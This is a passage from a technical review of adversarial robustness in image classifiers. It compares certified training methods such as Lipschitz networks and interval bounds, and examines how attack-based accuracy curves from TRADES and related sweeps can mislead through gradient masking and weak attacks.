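Much better networks now exist. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update orthogonal matrices directly during training and replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. This let them train 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Their CIFAR-10 comparisons include these models:

| Model | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
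|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers (2025) | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

If the test images were not used to choose the last model, its adversarial risk at 108/255 is at most 45.7% with 99% confidence. This bound is the 44.2% of test images that were uncertified or misclassified, plus 1.5 percentage points for sampling error.

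All five models are 1-Lipschitz, so the differences between them come from the design, the data and the loss. AOL's loss includes a temperature chosen for large radii. Without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but is 13 points less accurate on clean images than LipNeXt. Extra data improves both clean and certified accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that part of the trade-off comes from limited data.

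On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter design for two radii. The version for 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. The version for a radius of 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, with no change in $L$.

Denoised smoothing, described in the previous section, does far better at a radius of 1, with 74.4% clean and 52.4% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. The best smoothed classifier at a fixed noise level of 0.25 had 86.6% clean accuracy and 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, slightly larger than 108/255. LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images and takes much less compute to run. For a large radius on ImageNet, smoothing is the better choice if the user has enough compute.

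Standard transformers also do not satisfy a Lipschitz limit. An attention layer computes weights from its input and then multiplies the input by those weights, so its slope can grow without bound. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but according to Brau and colleagues, none has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Interval bounds through a small network

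The certificates in the table cover only small changes when the attacker is limited by the maximum norm. The usual maximum-norm radius on CIFAR-10 allows changes with a Euclidean length about four times the largest radius in the table. Interval bound propagation handles the maximum norm directly by computing a range for every value in the network.

Take an input $(0.5,\,0.4)$ and an attacker who can change each number by 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1=x_1-x_2$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2$, a ReLU follows, and the correct label's lead is

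$$z=1.05+\max(h_1,0)-\max(h_2,0).$$

1. The lowest $h_1$ combines the lowest $x_1$ with the highest $x_2$, so $h_1$ lies between $-0.1$ and 0.3. Similarly, $h_2$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
2. The ReLU turns the range of $h_1$ into 0 to 0.3 and leaves that of $h_2$ unchanged.
3. The lead is at least $1.05+0-1.1=-0.05$ and at most $1.05+0.3-0.7=0.65$.

The lower limit is negative, so the method cannot certify the input, even though the lead never falls below 0.05 and no attack succeeds. The limit is too low because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. $h_2$ reaches 1.1 only if $x_1$ is 0.6, but $\max(h_1,0)$ can be 0 only if $x_1$ is at most 0.5. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

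A slower method, branch and bound, splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether a ReLU's input is positive. If $h_1$ is positive, the lead is $1.05-2x_2$, which is at least 0.05. If $h_1$ is zero or negative, $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$, so $x_1+x_2$ is at most 1 and the lead is again at least 0.05. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves that the input is robust. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so the program often runs out of time on large networks.

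### Mixing an attack with the interval bound

Training can make the intervals tighter. Computing the loss from the lowest leads that the intervals allow gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Minimising this bound produces networks that interval bounds can certify, but these networks lose a lot of clean accuracy. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training on that bound alone produces networks that are hard to certify.

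De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, study losses that move from one bound to the other as a weight $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If $L_{\text{att}}$ is the loss under attack and $L_{\text{int}}$ the loss from the interval bounds, their simplest version, MTL-IBP, is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{att}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{int}}.$$

CC-IBP mixes the leads before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the two losses. An older method, SABR, also fits the pattern. It computes intervals over a small box around the attacked input, and the relative size of the box acts as $\alpha$.

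The same $\alpha$ can give different losses in MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. If the loss is 0.5 under attack and the interval bounds give 8, $\alpha=0.5$ gives 4.25 in MTL-IBP and 2 in Exp-IBP. The true worst-case loss could be above or below either number.

Setting $\alpha$ therefore does not bound risk in advance. Once training ends, $\alpha$ and the average loss together give a bound, but only for the training images. In MTL-IBP, every training image that is vulnerable or mislabelled adds at least $0.69\alpha$ to the total loss, so the share of such images is at most the average loss divided by $0.69\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$ this bound is 2.9 times the average loss, which could be informative. At $\alpha=0.01$ it is 145 times the average loss, which is almost certainly useless.

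### What happens as α rises

De Palma and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. Certified accuracy from branch and bound may rise and then fall. These test results come from networks whose values of $\alpha$ they had selected on held-out training images, using two different criteria:

| Maximum-norm radius | Loss | $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
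|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.9% | 61.1% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.0% | 63.7% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.5% | 60.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.7% | 63.3% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.6% | 35.1% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.2% | 33.5% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 52.0% | 35.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, raising $\alpha$ in CC-IBP increases certified accuracy by 2.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points. At 8/255, it increases certified accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.2, a trade-off few users would want.

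De Palma and colleagues found that the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss is not always the best one, contrary to an assumption in earlier work. They estimated the worst-case loss with branch and bound. For CC-IBP at 2/255, $\alpha=0.003$ gave the closest match, but $\alpha=0.01$ gave a higher sum of clean and certified accuracy. The user has to find $\alpha$ by trial, and the best value depends on the attack radius and on the program that will certify the network.

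The choice of verification program can matter more than $\alpha$. For a CC-IBP network trained for 2/255 with $\alpha=0.01$, interval bounds certify none of the test images. A method that also encloses each ReLU between two straight lines certifies 52.4%, and branch and bound, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image, certifies 63.8%. The upper bound on the same network's adversarial risk over the test set is therefore 100%, 47.6% or 36.2%, depending on the method. With a high $\alpha$, training relies much more on the intervals, and interval bounds certify nearly as many images as branch and bound. At 8/255 with $\alpha=0.5$, the three methods certify 34.0%, 34.0% and 35.3%.

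### Comparisons with equal tuning

Published comparisons of these methods are less reliable than their reported precision implies. *CTBENCH (2024)* retested certified training algorithms with the same training schedules and certification methods, and tuned each algorithm carefully. Almost all did better than in their original papers, and the apparent advantage of recent algorithms over older ones shrank considerably.

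A badly chosen $\alpha$ made SABR look much worse than it was on both clean and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, its published results at 1/255 were 28.9% clean and 20.5% certified. When De Palma and colleagues tuned it, mostly by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthening a penalty on large weights, it reached 38.7% and 25.9%, almost the same as CC-IBP's 38.6% and 26.4%.

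They tuned these TinyImageNet models on the evaluation images, which they describe as common practice. The certificates for individual images are still valid, but the accuracies are probably slightly higher than they would be on new images, as explained earlier for tuned bounds. On CIFAR-10 the effect seems small, since selecting $\alpha$ on held-out images gave nearly the same results.

Network design can also matter more than the form of the loss. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz limit in the maximum norm, reached 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about five points higher than any of the mixed losses achieved, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of their most certifiable versions. At 2/255, however, SortNet trailed CC-IBP by 12 points in clean accuracy and 7 in certified accuracy.

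## Experiments that vary the parameter and attack the result

For most image networks, the upper bounds anyone can prove on adversarial risk are far above the risk estimated from attacks. So most of the evidence that a parameter "controls" the trade-off comes from simpler experiments, in which researchers train the same network several times with different values of the parameter and measure each network's accuracy on clean images and under attack. Plotting the two accuracies gives a curve from which a user can pick a setting.

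Accuracy under attack can overstate true robust accuracy by much more at one parameter setting than at another, so a weak attack can distort the slope of the curve as well as its height.

### The TRADES sweep

In the best-known sweep, from 2019, Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at each of ten values of the TRADES penalty weight $1/\lambda$. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at a maximum-norm radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). They did the same on MNIST with a smaller network, 40 steps and a radius of 0.1.

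| Penalty weight | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, each increase in the weight lowers clean accuracy and raises attacked accuracy, but the gain per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of attacked accuracy and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points and loses 1.2. The reported spread between runs at those two settings is 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the 0.4-point gain is doubtful.

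Over the whole sweep, clean error rises from 8.7% to 18.3%, while the part of boundary error that the attack exposes falls from 64.8% to 31.1%. Their sum, the measured adversarial risk, falls by about 24 percentage points.

On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points while accuracy under attack rises by 4.6 points. Zhang, Xing and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST is an easier task. The distance between classes does not explain the difference between the datasets, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest images of different classes were about seven times the attack radius apart on both.

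The curve also applies to only one network design. At a weight of 1, a much larger network had 88.6% accuracy on clean inputs and 49.1% under attack, both higher than the ResNet-18's at the same weight.

### Two parameters at once

The trade-off in min-max adversarial training depends on at least two settings, the training radius and the share of each batch replaced with attacked images. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, tried 50 combinations of the two on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They trained with each combination ten times, tested with PGD at a fixed radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN, and averaged the results.

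Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting rose. Accuracy under attack rose at first, then dropped sharply when both settings were high, probably because the networks were too small to fit such strong attacks. In that region, raising either setting further lowers both accuracies, so neither setting can be used even to move robustness in the intended direction.

On SVHN the plotted surface had several separate peaks. Some of the bumps may come from the plotting, since Duesterwald and colleagues used cubic interpolation to turn 50 measured points into a grid of 900. But a separate search, which trained new networks at the settings it tried, also found two good regions far apart:

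| SVHN setting | Share attacked | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attacked accuracy | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| Highest with at most 14 points of clean accuracy lost | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

Ordinary training gave 99.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.4% under attack. The second setting lowers accuracy under attack by 1.7 points but raises clean accuracy by almost 15 points, and a user who looked only at accuracy under attack would have missed that gain.

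The procedure behind the second row is easy to copy. The user sets a limit on lost clean accuracy, trains networks at many settings, discards those that exceed the limit and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under attack. About 50 settings were enough to get close to the best result, whether they were chosen from a grid, at random or based on earlier results.

The budget does not guarantee a limit on the accuracy lost on test images. On MNIST, the setting that grid search chose under a budget of 1.6 points lost 1.8 on the test images, probably because the search had used a separate validation set. A more serious problem is that choosing the setting with the highest accuracy under PGD favours networks on which PGD happens to work badly, as well as networks that are robust. Duesterwald and colleagues did not recheck the selected networks with a different attack.

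### The same networks under other attacks

Zhang, Xing and colleagues attacked two of their larger CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, always with the same radius:

| Attack | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Gradient steps with momentum | 51.3% | 58.0% |
| DeepFool | 59.1% | 61.4% |
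| Carlini–Wagner | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| L-BFGS | 84.4% | 81.6% |

The last two attacks barely worked in this test. Their results alone would suggest that raising the penalty weight makes the network less robust, because when an attack nearly always fails, attacked accuracy is close to clean accuracy, which falls as the weight rises. Under PGD, raising the weight makes the network more robust. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 changes the result by only 0.2 points, which is mildly reassuring, but a longer run of the same search can still miss adversarial examples that the shorter run missed.

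Comparisons between training methods can flip in the same way. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and with MART, a method that puts extra weight on misclassified images. Under ten steps of PGD, MART had the higher accuracy, 53.6% to 52.1%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, TRADES had the higher accuracy, 47.6% to 46.7%. TRADES also had higher clean accuracy, so there appears to be a trade-off between the two methods under PGD, but TRADES is better on both measures when robustness is tested with AutoAttack.

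### When the penalty weight is too low

The most damaging case for attack-based curves concerns TRADES itself. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at three penalty weights, three times each, and lowered the learning rate in stages as is usual. These are the averages:

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
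|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

AutoAttack shows that the network with a penalty weight of 1 has an adversarial risk of at least 95% on the test images. Under PGD, the penalty weight has almost no effect on robustness, so a sensible user relying on PGD would choose this network for its extra seven points of clean accuracy.

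Chance plays a part too. With a constant learning rate and a weight of 3, two networks that differed only in their random seed came out like this:

- The normal one had 53.6% clean accuracy, 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack.
- The unstable one had 55.9% clean accuracy, 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack.

The unstable network looks better on both of the measurements that take little compute. Like many researchers, Li and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy during training, which selects for versions on which PGD fails.

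To count the failures, they called a network unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that tries random changes and needs no gradients. PGD should normally lower accuracy more, because it uses the network's weights and Square Attack doesn't. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, all ten networks were unstable at weight 1, seven of ten at weight 3 and none at weight 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the problem worse. With batches of 512, none of the ten networks at weight 3 was unstable.

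Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one network in six was unstable at weight 1 and none were at 3 or 6. However, the 2019 sweep used a smaller batch size of 128, the same high initial learning rate, and six weights of 1 or less. If any of its points are overestimates, they are probably at low weights, and the true curve would then be steeper than the published one.

Results from 2026 suggest that TRADES networks can be trained without this failure. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained TRADES networks of two sizes on three datasets. The gap between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack was 4.5 to 5.3 points in every case, close to the 4.3 points that Li and colleagues found for their normal networks.

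### Learning to defeat the training attack

Li and colleagues blame gradient masking, in which a network becomes hard to attack with gradient-based methods but does not become robust. TRADES training is prone to this because the inner search pushes the network's outputs on the original and altered images apart, while the outer update pulls them together. The update can lower the training objective either by making the network stable or by making the loss so jagged around each image that a ten-step search fails to find a strong attack.

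The jaggedness is measurable. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the altered input $x'$ where the search stopped. The score that Li and colleagues use is

$$r\|g\|_1-(x'-x)^\top g.$$

The score is the most that the loss could still rise within the attack radius if the gradient stayed constant. If the gradient is $(3,-1)$ and the radius $r$ is 0.1, the change $(0.1,-0.1)$ raises the loss most, by 0.4. An attack that stopped at $(0.1,\,0.05)$ would raise it by only 0.25, so its score would be $0.4-0.25=0.15$. A high score means that the attack had not finished. A score of zero does not mean that the attack found the change that raises the loss most, since the loss may be higher elsewhere within the radius.

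In the unstable runs, this score jumped during training while PGD accuracy hardly moved. Around the same time, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than the originals. Some networks later recovered on their own after one unusually large update. Li and colleagues imitate such an update by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass through the data whenever the score is too high. For the same random seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the normal networks' average, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

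Faster methods of adversarial training fail similarly but more abruptly. They save a lot of computation by replacing the inner search with a single gradient step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows one such run on CIFAR-10. At about the 91st pass through the data, the single-step attack suddenly stopped fooling the network on training images, and robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed. Clean accuracy barely changed. The network now gave the correct label to most of the training images it had been getting wrong, once the attack had altered them.

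Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under the training attack shows whether a model is vulnerable to other attacks. A user who sweeps a parameter therefore has to test every setting with attacks not used in training, including at least one that needs no gradients.

### One learning rate for each attacker

An attacker who does not know the network's weights has two main options: prepare altered images on substitute networks and hope that they also fool the target, or send the target many altered versions of an image and learn from its outputs. A parameter that improves robustness to one of these attacks can reduce robustness to the other.

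*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varies the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Zimmer and Karame trained networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, then attacked 1,000 test images at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. The query attack could send up to 500 queries per image.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attacks | Accuracy under query attacks |
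|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The lowest of the four rates is the best by a wide margin against transferred attacks but the worst against query-based attacks. The same trade-off appears on ImageNet, with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 there raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 11% to 20%, but lowered it from 34% to 12% under query-based attacks and reduced clean accuracy by 22 points.

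Zimmer and Karame explain this by arguing that a high learning rate leads to a smoother loss. Smoothness forces a query attack to make larger changes to the input, but it also makes the target more like the attacker's substitutes, which tend to be smooth, so attacks prepared on them transfer more easily. The measurements are better evidence for this effect on transfer than the theory, which supports it less well than they suggest. A rougher target on its own raises their bound on the chance of a successful transfer, and the bound falls only if the gradients of the target and substitute also become different enough to outweigh this.

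They then searched 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other training settings for one that does well against both attackers. A single network trained with their recommended combination had 87% accuracy on clean inputs, 51% under transferred attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training made the same network design much more robust, with 86%, 69% and 68% on the same measures, though it takes far more computation. These tests don't include an attacker who knows the weights, against whom ordinary networks have almost no accuracy.

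The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack also depends a lot on how the attack is prepared. The TRADES network with weight 1 kept 48.9% accuracy when attacked directly. It kept 70.1% when Zhang, Xing and colleagues prepared the changes to its inputs on another adversarially trained network, and 87.6% when they prepared them on an ordinary one.

### Other radii and other images

A curve measured at one attack radius is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one. Every attack allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger, so robust accuracy cannot rise as $r$ grows, but the experiment does not bound how far it may fall. Extrapolating to a different norm is equally unreliable, because a Euclidean attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixel values, while the maximum norm limits the change to each one.

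Accuracy can fall on new images even when the attack stays the same. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested an adversarially trained transformer on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images meant to resemble CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 85.0% on CIFAR-10 to 72.8%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 43.6% to 25.1%. They also tested a version in which they had trained only a small set of extra parameters. Under PGD, it was two points less accurate than the full version on CIFAR-10 but two points more accurate on the new images. A setting chosen from the trade-off curve for one test set may therefore be the wrong choice for slightly different images.

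### Recent methods that claim a better curve

Several recent training methods aim to improve clean and attacked accuracy together. Wang, Ye and colleagues start from an experiment on boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's final robustness and, at the right strength, raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images seriously harmed robustness. A plausible reason is that the network will misclassify images so close to the boundary under a full-radius attack however it is trained, so forcing it to fit their attacked versions only distorts the boundary.

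Their method therefore uses a smaller radius for boundary samples and adds a penalty. To compute the penalty, it makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's output on this blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes a network's scores. In ordinary networks, the scores change more on images where the attack succeeds than on images where it fails. In adversarially trained networks, they change less on the images where the attack succeeds. Wang and Liu conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive on those images, and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. A simpler possibility is that the network is unsure about these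 images to begin with, so a small change in the scores is enough to flip the label.

Their remedy is to penalize scores that change unevenly along the path from the original image to the attacked one. If the correct label's score is 2.0 at the start and 1.0 at the end, it should be 1.5 halfway. A linear classifier's scores always change evenly, even when they change steeply and an attacker can easily fool it. The penalty therefore cannot bound adversarial risk by itself, and any benefit has to be established by testing.

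In their October 2026 paper on sparse fine-tuning, Wang, Ding and Wang start from a transformer already trained on ImageNet. They run one pass of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients, then train only the top 5% of the parameters in the main layers. The usual low-memory alternative, LoRA, freezes the original network and trains small added matrices.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. ReBAT is a 2023 method that averages the network's weights during training and rebalances the strength of the attack against that of the weight updates.

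| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Min-max adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | The same with Wang and Liu's penalty | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with Wang and Liu's penalty | 82.6% | 51.0% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with the method of Wang, Ye and colleagues | 82.8% | 51.7% |
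| ViT-B transformer | Adversarial training of all parameters | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| ViT-B transformer | LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B transformer | Sparse fine-tuning | 82.6% | 41.6% |

The two penalty-based methods beat their baselines on both measures here, by between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from the effects of different setups. For example, Wang, Ye and colleagues list Wang and Liu's method at 82.3% and 50.8% on the PreActResNet-18, while Wang and Liu report 82.6% and 51.0%. On both measures, that discrepancy is more than half of Wang and Liu's reported improvement over ReBAT.

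The choice of baseline also matters. Consistency-AT, an older method that trains a model to give similar outputs on two attacked versions of the same image, reaches 83.4% accuracy on clean images and 47.7% under attack on the ResNet-18. Both figures are within 0.3 points of those for the method of Wang, Ye and colleagues, and results vary by about that much between runs. With Wang and Liu's penalty added, Consistency-AT reaches 84.1% and 49.0%, better than the newer method on both measures.

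Wang and Liu's penalty sometimes only moves a model along the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Added to MART on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Added to TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by about 0.4 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.2.

Sparse fine-tuning clearly beats LoRA on this network, but compared with training every parameter, it loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.4 points under attack. On two other transformers, it was worse than full training on both measures, by 4.6 to 5.0 points on clean images and 2.1 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack. Wang, Ding and Wang say that the method does not eliminate the trade-off. It reduces peak memory use by about 15% but does not save time.

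Increasing the share of parameters trained lowers accuracy under AutoAttack only somewhere above 7%. Raising the share from 1% to 7% improved clean accuracy from 81.5% to 82.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 41.7%. Training all the parameters raised clean accuracy further, to 85.0%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 41.2%.

### How far the frontier has moved

Larger networks and more data have raised accuracy, both on clean images and under attack, much more than these refinements have. When Wang, Ye and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the accuracy of plain min-max training rose from 82.9% to 87.5% on clean images and from 46.7% to 51.0% under AutoAttack, with no new method and no extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images raised both accuracies of TRADES by more than five points. But a network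 with more parameters is not always more robust. The ViT-B transformer in the table has 85 million parameters, several times as many as the ResNet-18, and is less accurate under attack.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. It has higher clean and attacked accuracy than every network in the 2019 TRADES sweep, even though the sweep used a weaker attack. The sweep shows how much clean accuracy one small network lost as its penalty weight rose. It doesn't measure the minimum loss that robustness requires on CIFAR-10.
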